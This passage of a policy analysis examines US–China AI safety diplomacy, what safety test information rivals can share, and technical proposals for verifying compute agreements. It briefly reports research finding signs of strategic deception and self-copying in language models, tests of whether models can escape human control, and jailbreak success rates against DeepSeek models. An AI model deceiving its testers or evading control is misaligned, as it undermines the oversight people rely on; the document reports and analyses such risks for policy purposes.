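The official lists of participants fit this description only partly. The Chinese delegation also included people from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission and the internet regulator, and the State Department co-led the American delegation. But the lists give organisations and omit most individuals' names, so they don't show how much each person knew about AI. Hass blames poor diplomatic preparation. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he calls the meeting "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations of the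 agenda.

Suppose an American in such a meeting describes a test in which an AI model hid its abilities from its testers. A Chinese diplomat who can't judge the test has to treat the description as an unverified claim, and may suspect that the Americans want to slow China down. Chinese state media have since accused Washington of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. An engineer in Beijing could judge the test, but only if the diplomat brought home enough detail for the engineer to repeat it.

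A delegate who wants chips may understand the test and still have a reason to look unimpressed, because Beijing could hardly ask for chips in return for a safety measure it admitted wanting for its own sake. Singer thinks Washington should reject any such trade, and Sheehan argues that a government that improves safety only as a concession will do it half-heartedly. This incentive also made China's response in Geneva hard to interpret, since China might have doubted the risks or been holding out for something in return. Kosygin's refusal to discuss missile defence alone at Glassboro in 1967 was similarly ambiguous.

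Better-chosen delegates would solve the problem only if Beijing had sent the wrong people by mistake. If it sent diplomats because it wanted to discuss export controls, the mismatch reflected its priorities, and sending more engineers would not have changed them. Xiao, Sun and colleagues view the Geneva talks more favorably, calling them a cautious but meaningful step. But Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, also notes that the governments then went more than two years without another official AI dialogue.

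### Human control over nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had announced the same view that April, and Kahl later said they were proud that the leaders had endorsed it.

The governments had been working on it too. Sullivan (2026), who was Biden's national security adviser, recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the statement took more than a year to negotiate. By his account, negotiations began in 2023, before the experts announced their agreement, although the experts may have reached it privately earlier. The United States had already adopted the principle as policy in 2022, so the negotiators mainly had to persuade China. Sullivan writes that Beijing distrusted American proposals for reducing risk and that Russia had opposed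 similar language elsewhere. He calls unofficial talks valuable but does not credit them with the statement. They may have made the idea more familiar to Chinese officials, but confirming this would require Chinese records.

The statement also probably did not change either side's strategic calculations. Neither government was known to be planning to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, and neither offered the other a way to check. China did make a small sacrifice by siding publicly with Washington on a point that Russia had resisted. The statement still allowed both countries to use AI for early warning and for advising commanders. Sun Chenghao of CISS considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

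### How Chinese views of AI risk changed

According to *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026), Chinese regulators at first focused mainly on "content security", which meant stopping AI systems from producing politically sensitive material. In July 2024, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for oversight to ensure that AI was safe. In February 2025, several leading Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua, launched a national network for AI safety research.

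That September the authorities published an updated safety framework. In it they warned that AI could make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons easier to develop, that a system might copy itself beyond human control, and that open models, which dominate Chinese AI, make it easier for misuse to spread.

Chinese experts still disagreed about how advanced AI would become. At the Brookings webinar in January 2025, Lu Chuanying of the Tsinghua team doubted that existing methods would lead to AGI. His colleague Xiao Qian said that other Chinese scientists strongly believed AI was heading toward AGI. A leader who shares Lu's view will see less danger in a race for AGI, even if an American explains the risks well.

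In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab, a large state-backed research institute, published tests of 18 language models in seven areas of risk, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-copying and deception. Knight and Singer report that the laboratory identified biological and chemical risks in most of the models and warning signs of strategic deception in several. The laboratory's own report was more cautious. Its researchers found that no model had crossed any of their red lines, but could not rule out that most had crossed a lower, early-warning line for biology and chemistry. Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, called the results similar to his company's.

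Foreign research influenced these tests. American researchers had studied the risks of advanced AI for longer, and the Shanghai categories resemble theirs. But much of that work was public, so Chinese scientists did not need a private dialogue to learn about it. They also ran the tests themselves, which gave their government direct evidence rather than an American warning. Unlike the Soviet scientists who used American smoke estimates to check the nuclear winter theory, the Shanghai researchers could test the AI models directly.

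The Shanghai tests cannot have started the change in official views, because the Central Committee had called for safety oversight a year earlier. They may have influenced the framework of September 2025, although two months is a short time to revise a government document. Chinese officials also had earlier results available from researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, who reported in December 2024 that two open models could copy themselves when told to and given the right tools.

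Domestic politics probably made Chinese officials more willing to listen. The Communist Party already insisted on controlling what AI said, so it did not need new aims to want control over what AI did. Knight and Singer think Beijing increasingly recognised that poor risk management could hold back its AI industry. Chinese models had also improved so much that China now faced dangers from its own systems. Many of the questions seem to have come from foreign papers, and Chinese tests made the answers more credible to officials who already had reasons to care.

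It is less clear how much Chinese companies changed their practices. US government testers found that DeepSeek's model R1-0528 accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. When the testers used standard methods of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's models gave harmful answers 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models. The testers worked for a rival government, but DeepSeek publishes its models, so Chinese researchers could repeat the tests.

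### Washington's change of course

American policy moved in the opposite direction. President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In February the United States refused to sign the joint declaration at an AI summit in Paris, and in June it removed "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute. In September Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

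The election explains the revocation, which the Republican Party had promised the previous July. DeepSeek's R1 is unlikely to have prompted it, because DeepSeek released the model on the day of Trump's order that January. R1 was close to the best American systems, though, and its success may have hardened American policy afterwards, which would fit the race models' prediction that close rivals may hurry. New evidence about AI's dangers does not explain the revocation either, since that evidence was growing and the unofficial talks continued.

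Experts in the talks also had trouble reaching the people who made the new policy. According to China Focus, Americans who attend unofficial dialogues and those who brief Congress on AI strategy mostly belong to separate professional circles. Chinese research institutions are closer to the state, so their findings can reach officials more easily. This also makes foreigners wonder whether a Chinese colleague is giving a personal view or the government's.

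### The case for track two and against it

David Edelman, a former US official in the Brookings dialogue, argues that people in government don't have time for a hundred hours of discussion on one subject. Outside experts can explore an idea, and governments can deny any connection to it if it fails. Former officials can also tell their old colleagues what they learn. The American team in the Thailand series met Pentagon officials before its trip and planned to meet them again afterwards.

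One participant in that series told DefenseScoop that without track-two talks, AI would probably not have been among the agreed results of the November 2023 summit. The participant spoke anonymously and had an interest in crediting the talks. AI might have been included anyway, because ChatGPT's success had made it hard for leaders to ignore and both countries had signed a declaration on AI risk at a British summit two weeks earlier.

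Sullivan thinks that unofficial talks cannot replace direct contact between governments, and Edelman does not claim otherwise. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked seven former American officials and six people involved in unofficial AI talks to rate twelve possible topics for an official dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using AI to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The people involved in unofficial talks were more hopeful about almost every topic. The sample is very small and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the former officials had first-hand experience of how such negotiations fail.

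It is also hard to tell whether the unofficial talks work. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams published nothing for their first few years, which Meserole thinks helped people speak freely. But this also means that outsiders depend largely on participants' accounts of the talks' success. Hass says that progress comes suddenly, after meetings where nothing seems to happen. He may be right, but then a fruitless meeting can never count as evidence of failure. Dated copies of the early memos, and a list of the offices that received them, would let historians test at least some of the claims.

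Some American critics think the talks mainly serve Beijing, which can use them to look responsible and delay measures it dislikes. In Townhall (2026), an American who had met Chinese party advisers and laboratory directors wrote that they all raised the same complaints in the same order, beginning with export controls, and suggested talking about managing risk only afterwards. This sounds like a prepared message, although people who all resent export controls might well raise them first.

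The talks also give each side a chance to spy on the other. The former senior official in the Thailand series assumes someone at every meeting is there to collect information on the Americans. The official doesn't mind, because an intelligence report is a faster way to get a warning to the Chinese government. But anything a participant should have kept secret would reach Beijing just as fast.

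## What can be shared without helping the rival

Anyone who meets experts from a rival country has to decide in advance what not to share. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a guide to unofficial talks published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, distinguishes two possible harms of careless talk. One is proliferation, the spread of knowledge about how to build AI systems that can be weapons or that have both civilian and military uses. The other is unintended capabilities disclosure, in which a participant reveals how good her country's systems are when her government wanted to keep that secret.

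Safety research can lead to proliferation because it often makes AI more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training then makes the model more likely to give answers they like. Developers can use this to stop a model from giving dangerous advice, but the training also makes the model better at following instructions, including military ones.

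A rival can use a capabilities disclosure to plan, even though it learns nothing about how to build AI. If it hears that a country has excellent AI cyber defences, it can invest in better attacks or compete in some other way. If it hears that the AI in a country's critical infrastructure is unreliable, it knows what to attack.

People can disclose a capability without describing it. If an engineer mentions that her company has started testing for a particular dangerous skill, her listeners may infer that its models are close to having it. If she keeps bringing up AI-designed bioweapons, they may infer that someone in her country has seen something alarming. Guest and Williams are unsure whether such leaks would make a race worse. Security agencies tend to assume the worst about a rival, so an accurate leak might calm them. But ChatGPT surprised many governments, which suggests that they can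 also underestimate AI.

### Four risks and four areas of research

Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and 20 colleagues examined cooperation on safety research in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They describe four risks:

- Joint work could advance AI as a whole, which a government will dislike if it wants to be the only one with a new capability.
- It could help the rival more than oneself.
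- It could expose secrets about other things. For example, a study of how AI might attack a country's computer networks needs details of those networks.
- It could give a hostile partner an opening, such as a chance to hide a backdoor in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues then assess four areas of research for these risks. They judge that rivals can work together more easily on verification and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't say that rivals should avoid the harder two.

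Verification research mostly tests claims that someone has already made, so it is unlikely to make AI more capable. Checking whether a company trained a model on a given set of data, for instance, reveals less than finding out what data it used. The main dangers are that inspectors in a data centre will learn about its chips and security, and that a partner will build a way to fake compliance into the verification tools. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

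Protocols are written procedures, such as a company's safety framework or a common definition of an AI incident. They mostly record what both sides already know, so neither has to reveal much. The risk is political, because countries and companies try to write standards that favour themselves.

Infrastructure for safety research, which includes computers and software, is harder to share safely because people can use the same computers to build dangerous systems. But some testing software, such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot, probably reveals no national secrets.

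Evaluations measure what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Testers use elicitation techniques to get a model's best performance and find the limit of its ability. These techniques can also improve the model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their systems. Bucknall and colleagues see less danger in testing for false or biased answers, or in working out how to keep test questions out of training data.

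*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites their paper but is more optimistic about testing. It lists certain risk evaluations, along with verification and standards, as areas where competitors can cooperate, and compares this to Boeing and Airbus working together on aviation safety. The comparison is imperfect because a rival state could use shared AI test results to develop weapons, which Airbus can't do with Boeing's safety data.

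### Governance or technical detail

Most of the topics Guest and Williams consider safe are about governance. These topics include how companies check models before release, how countries regulate AI, which red lines everyone should respect, and how to keep dangerous AI away from third countries. Participants can also discuss how an AI catastrophe might happen, if they stick to published research.

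Guest and Williams also accept some technical subjects, such as detecting when an AI system behaves abnormally and keeping systems from different developers safe when they interact. They would share methods for testing whether a model can evade human control, for instance by copying itself to an outside server. They would be more careful with tests of whether a model can help make a weapon, because a good test includes ways of getting the model to help. A rival has less use for an AI that escapes the rival's control, although engineers could use some of the evasion tests to build better AI agents for any purpose.

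RAND is more cautious and suggests that avoiding technical cooperation may be safer. A developer could use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese companies that are short of chips. RAND concedes that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of this anyway, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress speeds up. It prefers talks on risk management, red lines and incident reporting. The United States might learn something about reporting from China, since all three Chinese AI regulations RAND examined in January 2025 required it.

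Sheehan thinks this leaves out one of the most useful subjects, how to test for dangerous abilities such as discovering new pathogens. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), where he works, also wants talks to begin with testing for extreme risks, because the tests in both countries are new and mostly not standardised. Sheehan suggests that if a technique makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Americans should want even their adversaries to use it. If the details are too sensitive, the two sides can talk about general approaches.

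The earlier payoffs for two racing states give a rough idea of how much of its chance of winning a state can give up by sharing such a technique and still gain. Suppose the technique cuts the risk of disaster by a quarter, one state already uses it, and each state has an even chance of winning. Suppose also that both will race whatever happens, and that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If the risk without the technique is 30%, the state that has it gains by sharing as long as its chance of winning falls by less than about 7 percentage points. If the risk is 5%, the limit is about 1 point. Two officials with the same view of China may therefore disagree about sharing because they have different estimates of the risk from AI.

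### A model that gives dangerous biological help

Suppose American testers find that an unreleased model gives an untrained person substantial help towards making a biological weapon. They could tell their Chinese counterparts any of these things:

| What they disclose | What the rival learns | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| That the test exists | Americans take the danger seriously | Start its own tests |
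| How they organise it | Who tests, when, and what result would stop a release | Run better tests |
| The overall result | The model crossed a danger line | Revise its view of the risk and of the American lead |
| The questions | Which tasks the testers think matter | Test its own models, or train them to score higher |
| The domain data | The biology behind the right answers | Build the capability directly |

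Disclosing that a test for biological weapons risk exists reveals very little, because the Chinese authorities have already warned that AI could make such weapons easier to develop. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* reports that newer Chinese guidance also lists the risk of models deceiving their testers or breaking out of test environments. Announcing that testing had suddenly begun would reveal more.

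How testers organise their work is also fairly safe to share. They might explain that they compare people who use the model with people who have only a search engine, or that they don't report to the team that wants to release the model. This would help a Chinese laboratory run a careful test without telling it any biology.

The overall result is a capabilities disclosure. Nobody can learn to make a weapon from a single score, but the score could show how far ahead the Americans are. They could limit this by saying only that the model crossed the threshold, not by how much, or by waiting until its release, when foreigners can test it themselves.

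Disclosure starts to help a rival once it includes the test questions. A developer who wanted a model with this skill could use them to measure progress and to learn which tasks the experts consider important. The elicitation techniques would also help such a developer. The domain data would help anyone who obtained it, with or without AI. A large state has its own biologists, so the greater danger may be a leak to a group that has none.

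Sharing the result of a biological test is safer than sharing its questions. The reverse may be true for a test of whether a model deceives people, because the questions are less useful to an attacker and the result may still reveal how advanced the model is. *MAD problem* describes a plan like this, in which the two countries would agree on how to test models but keep the findings to themselves. It also quotes the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who says that data for monitoring safety are hard to distinguish from information that matters for developing AI.

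### What a doubtful rival would need to see

A Chinese official who hears only the overall result of a test for a dangerous AI capability cannot check it. Sharing the test questions would let his engineers see the danger for themselves, but it would also help them build the capability.

Ding found a similar problem when he studied American help with nuclear safety. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises his finding that sharing complex safety technology takes close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing secrets. A convincing biological test of an AI model is too complex to explain in outline, unlike the early coded locks on nuclear weapons.

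The rival could write its own questions or use public ones, as Shanghai AI Lab largely did for the biological tests it published in 2025. The rival's officials would then have hard evidence, and the Americans would have shared only their methods. But testers who are bad at drawing out a model's abilities will underestimate it, so a poorly run test could persuade Beijing that the Americans had exaggerated.

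Many Chinese companies publish their models, so American testers could also run their secret questions on one. The result would reveal nothing about American models, and it would give Chinese officials a reason to look more closely at their own.

*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends delayed release and tiered access, in which only some people see the most sensitive material. Delay works better for test results than for biological information, because a score from an outdated model reveals little, while a dangerous laboratory method stays dangerous. Researchers are also developing ways to prove a claim without revealing the data behind it.

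### The case for sharing nothing

Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reject cooperation with Beijing on AI safety. In Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), they argue that China treats AI as a zero-sum contest and will use any help for its own ends. Their main technical precedent is a 2006 agreement that made the AP1000, a reactor from the American company Westinghouse, central to China's nuclear energy programme. Over the next decade, they write, entities tied to the Chinese government stole the company's designs and data, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor.

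The Westinghouse case is a good reason not to hand over designs or let a partner into one's networks. It is weaker evidence against warning a rival about a danger, because the partnership was meant from the start to transfer technology.

Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under Biden, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to catch up. Writing before the Beijing summit of May 2026, he estimates that China is about eight months behind. He would tighten export controls until the gap was 18 or 24 months, and expects Beijing to negotiate seriously only then. But he accepts that both countries want to stop terrorists from making biological weapons with AI, and he would allow a dialogue limited to safety.

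American suspicion has since grown. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, training a model on the output of another company's model. China called the accusation groundless. If it is true, it supports McGuire's view of Chinese intentions, but it also suggests that Chinese companies can learn a lot about American AI without safety talks.

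Withholding safety information can also harm the leading country. A disease made with help from a Chinese model would not stay in China. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), citing Concordia AI, says that only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety test results with any release over the past year. The other five may have tested without publishing, but if they didn't know which dangers to test for, the United States would put its own people at risk by withholding that information.

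A government that shares nothing is also likely to hear less in return. Former American officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said that talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Sheehan adds that without information about the other side's safeguards, leaders in both countries will assume there are none.

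McGuire could reply that a warning won't help if Beijing cares more about catching up than about the risk. This objection is stronger against warnings meant to slow the race than against warnings about bioweapons, because a company can add safeguards and keep developing its models. Still, users can remove safeguards from a published model, so Chinese companies might have to stop publishing some of their best models and would then lose customers and influence.

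The hawkish case is therefore convincing for test questions and biological data, but weak for the existence and organisation of tests, much of which is already public. Tsinghua CISS says that Beijing has called for substantive technical engagement but has not published a clear agenda. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Explaining how to organise a test would be fairly safe, but the exchange could instead cover how to get a model to show its most dangerous abilities, which would be unsafe to share.

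## Proposals for verifying AI claims and agreements, 2023 to 2026

Two governments that agree to limit AI will each want to check that the other is complying, but neither will want to show the other its best models. Weapons inspectors have long faced a similar problem. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this problem explains a large share of past failures to control arms.

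### Why states refuse inspectors

When two rivals both build weapons, each spends a lot of money to get a result they could have negotiated for free. The usual explanation is that each expects the other to cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state that means to comply could let inspectors in. But inspectors also learn other things, such as how to attack the base they are checking for banned missiles. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

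An agreement therefore has to meet two conditions. Monitoring must catch cheating often enough that cheating doesn't pay, and it must not teach the monitoring state so much that attacking or building more weapons becomes its best choice. The first condition is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt to arm in a given period, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period. S is what the two states together save by avoiding a conflict, G is what the cheater gains if the attempt succeeds, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ is how much a state values the next period compared with this one.

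Suppose the things in dispute are worth 10 in total. A conflict now would leave the monitoring state with 5 and the other state with 3, but the other state could get 7 if it armed first. S is then 2 and G is 4. If δ is 0.9, k is 0.1 and a secret attempt to arm has a 30% chance of success in each period, monitoring has to catch at least 35% of attempts, provided it reveals nothing else. The second condition limits what else it can reveal. That information can raise the monitoring state's expected result from a conflict to no more than about 5.9. If the other state can arm faster, with a 40% chance of success in each period, monitoring has to catch 57% of attempts and can safely reveal less, because the limit falls to about 5.5.

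Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. One is the period between the world wars, when the great powers limited battleships but not armies or aircraft. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers would report a violation in time. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so inspectors would have had to go inside to check compliance. Britain opposed such inspections, partly because the Admiralty wanted to hide how low the country's stocks of war material had run.

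In Iraq in the 1990s, inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question staff of the office that hid his weapons programmes. The same office guarded him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping his opponents. Saddam obstructed visits to these sites even though he had suspended the programmes by 1996. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

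The INF Treaty of 1987 is their example of a mild trade-off. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories. They later proposed access to a single missile plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The negotiators knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

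The evidence shows that officials worried about spying, but it is harder to show that this worry prevented the agreements. An official who dislikes a treaty for other reasons can always say that inspectors would be spies. Soviet leaders eventually decided that their own military's objections were more about hiding waste and incompetence than protecting secrets. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents are influential only because the trade-off usually rules out inspections strict enough to satisfy them. Their argument doesn't fit the American disputes over Soviet nuclear tests well, because officials kept alleging violations after seismologists outside the Soviet Union had good evidence against the allegations.

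### Whether AI is easier to inspect than a missile

AI is in one respect easier to inspect than a missile, because developers train the largest models on thousands of specialised chips. These chips need a lot of power and cooling, and very few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

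A missile is plainly a weapon, but the same AI chips can train a medical model or one that attacks computer networks. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that only the code and data differ. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the dilemma this creates for states, which want to restrict a technology's military use without losing its civilian benefits. AI models are also easy to copy. Inspectors can watch a missile factory, but anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it unnoticed and run the copies on ordinary hardware.

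The trade-off is also severe because the evidence is stored alongside the secrets. A chip's memory can show that a state is training a banned model, but it also contains part of that model, which a rival would want to steal.

Cryptography may help states verify records while limiting what they disclose. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the file, and any change to the file gives a different code. A state can therefore hand over a record's hash now and the record itself only if an inspector later asks for it. The inspector can then check that nobody has altered the record. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI agreements credible without exposing either side's secrets. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) is more cautious, noting that technology that improves monitoring can also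 improve espionage.

### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

The simplest proposal is to check that a state has only the chips it declares and keeps them where it says it does. Monitors would record each new chip at the factory and follow it through packaging and shipping to a registered owner. Inspectors would then visit data centres, compare serial numbers with the register and install cameras to make sure no chips leave.

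*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says governments could begin such inspections immediately if they allowed access. It also describes chips that prove their location. A chip answers signals from servers around the world, and the time each answer takes limits how far the chip can be from that server. This would reveal less than an inspection, but someone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another device answer in its place.

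Physical inspections reveal the size and layout of a data centre, and perhaps its security arrangements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says they are ready to use now but take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites work by Miles Brundage and colleagues on the most demanding kind of audit, which adds short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample chips to look for active deception. Brundage and colleagues do not think such an audit is feasible yet.

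Hidden chips are the greatest threat to confidence in a count. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that most gave more attention to watching known chips than to finding unknown ones. They cite estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but only 15% of the total to specific buildings. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments could probably find more.

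Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but smaller ones look more like ordinary buildings. As developers learn to train capable models with less computing power, a violation will need fewer chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other controls do. Scher and Thiergart add that several small sites could share one training run. They would rather track chips from the factory than search for hidden sites. Tracking from the factory works well for new chips but does not find chips that owners already have.

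### Catching a hidden training run

A list of chips doesn't show what they have been used for. While a model is training, each chip holds some of its weights, the numbers that the model learns. To provide evidence of how chips are used, Shavit proposes that each chip's built-in software should copy these weights to the owner's storage at random moments and keep a hash of them. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew when the next copy was due could load harmless weights just beforehand.

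Inspectors would then choose chips at random from the register. They would check each chip's serial number, read its saved hashes and look for signs of tampering. The owner would have to show which training run produced each set of weights.

Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors need to check. Suppose a state owns 100,000 H100 chips and secretly uses some of them for a year on a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations. The run needs about 4,030 chips, or 4% of the total. If each chip saves its weights once every ten days on average, there is a 95% chance that a chip in the run has done so in the past 30 days. A random check therefore has about a 3.8% chance of exposing the run. The chance that 60 checks all miss it is 0.962⁶⁰, or about 10%, so inspectors who check five chips a month have about a 90% chance of catching the run by the end of the year.

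Smaller runs use fewer chips and are much harder to catch:

| Operations in the hidden run | Chips needed for a year | Checks a year for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 |
| 3.14 × 10²³ (the size of GPT-3, a 2020 model) | 10 | 24,300 |

Shavit estimates that about 230 inspectors could watch for runs of 10²⁵ operations across 10 million faster chips worldwide, compared with about 280 inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2021. Doubling the number of chips at the same speed would roughly double the number of checks needed.

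Several weaknesses make the calculation less reassuring. Only weights saved after a run has passed the legal limit are evidence of a violation. The figures in the table count operations beyond that limit, so the odds apply to a run at least twice the permitted size. Detection is also slow, because the chance of catching even the largest run in any one month is only about 17%, and delay can make restraint harder to sustain. The most serious weakness is that inspectors can choose only chips on the register, so no number of checks will catch a run on unlisted chips.

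The saving software doesn't exist in the form Shavit describes, and many older chips lack the security features to support it. Someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can usually defeat its protections, so he wants inspectors to look for damage.

### Watching the cables and the power

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend several independent layers of checks, so that a state that defeated one would still face the others. They propose records on the chips, sensors that measure how much power the chips use, and devices that copy the data passing between chips. The sensors and copying devices could work with existing chips, which matters if the rival's government doesn't trust the chipmaker.

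Inspectors could use the power readings to estimate how much computing a data centre could have done, subtract the work its owner can prove, and check whether enough is left for a banned run. In Shavit's example, the hidden run uses 4% of the state's chip time, so the owner would have to account for more than 96% to rule it out.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway that all data entering or leaving a data centre would have to pass through. It would work as follows:

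- The gateway calculates hashes of the data and sends only the hashes to the foreign inspectors.
- An optical splitter gives the owner a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so it can see that no secrets are leaving with the hashes.
- The gateway rewrites parts of each message that could hide a code, such as its exact timing, using random numbers that neither side controls.
- Inspectors later pick hashes at random, and the owner delivers the matching data to a protected facility that checks them without showing them to the inspectors.

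If a data centre's owner has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much data the centre handles.

The design resembles the Open Skies Treaty, an older solution to the fear of spying. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* explains that the treaty allows a country to inspect a foreign surveillance plane before it flies overhead, or to supply the plane itself. In both cases, the country being observed can control what the equipment collects.

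Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus a relatively small amount for parts. As of June 2026, they had published a specification but not a working device. The gateway would also make it hard to send out the results of a secret run, but it wouldn't directly prevent the run. Someone could still carry the results out on a disk, so guards would have to watch the building. The device also does not deal with codes hidden in users' requests to a model.

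Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder method that needs no access to a company's code. Inspectors could restrict the connections between groups of chips, with for example 128 chips in each group. Each group could still run a model that answers users' questions, which needs little outside communication, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. The method does not reveal what the chips compute inside each group, and more efficient training over slow connections would weaken it.

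### Re-running part of the training

If a company admits to a large training run but says it used only permitted data and stayed below the limit, repeating the run to check this would take as much computing power as the original. Shavit adapts a technique called proof of learning, which takes less.

The company keeps a record of the run, including the data in order, the settings, the random starting weights and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. Inspectors pick a few pairs of consecutive copies and repeat the training steps from the earlier copy to see whether they arrive at the later one. Chips do arithmetic slightly differently, so the results won't match exactly and the inspectors have to allow some error. They also check that the recorded training produces the weights that randomly inspected chips saved during the run.

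To protect the company's secrets, all this would happen on a separate group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The inspectors would see only whether the record passed.

Researchers have already found ways to fake the records in the original technique. Shavit's version is harder to secure because a government might spend more on a convincing fake than the original run cost. He suggests making companies commit to their data and settings before training begins, when they can't yet know which weights the chips will save. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. But the two countries would still have to build a computing facility that both trusted, and Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order".

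### Testing a model without seeing it

An American government that wanted to test a Chinese model for dangerous biological knowledge would need to do so without revealing its questions or seeing the model itself, which the developer would want to protect. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The developer would load the encrypted model, and the examiners would load their encrypted questions. The chip would run the test and output only the agreed result, perhaps a pass or a fail. It could also output a hash of the model, so inspectors could check that the model the developer later released was the one tested.

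Nvidia already sells chips with a feature of this kind. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of the test to be available soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-funded state. The hardware is hard for two rivals to trust in any case. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture that would give enough assurance against a highly capable attacker, so they designed their gateway to work without a processor that both sides trust.

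Even if the hardware worked perfectly, the result would not persuade Chinese officials, because they would still have to trust the American claim that the secret questions measure a real danger. The two sides could let a few scientists from each country read some of the questions.

### Interviews, whistleblowers and spies

People who work on a secret project can reveal almost any kind of violation, including hidden chips. Baker and colleagues propose protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work, none of which needs new hardware. Britain learned more about Soviet germ weapons from Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected in 1989, than from the first official visit. Coe and Vaynman note that the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law exposed Iraqi programmes that inspectors had missed for years.

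The chance that a project is exposed depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. If each person has a 1% chance of talking in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 500 people has a 99% chance of being exposed that year, and a project with 50 has a 39% chance. In practice, the chances aren't independent, because a government can choose loyal staff and threaten all their families.

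Testimony also reveals more than whether a state has complied. An engineer in an interview may describe how a model works, and the rival's spies may try to recruit her. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points out that intelligence gathering has the advantage of needing no permission. However, a government that relies on a secret source may be unable to show its evidence to anyone else.

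### "We stopped" and "this model is dangerous"

Most of these methods check a state's conduct, such as whether it has stopped training large models, while testing a model checks a finding about the model itself, such as whether it can help someone make a biological weapon.

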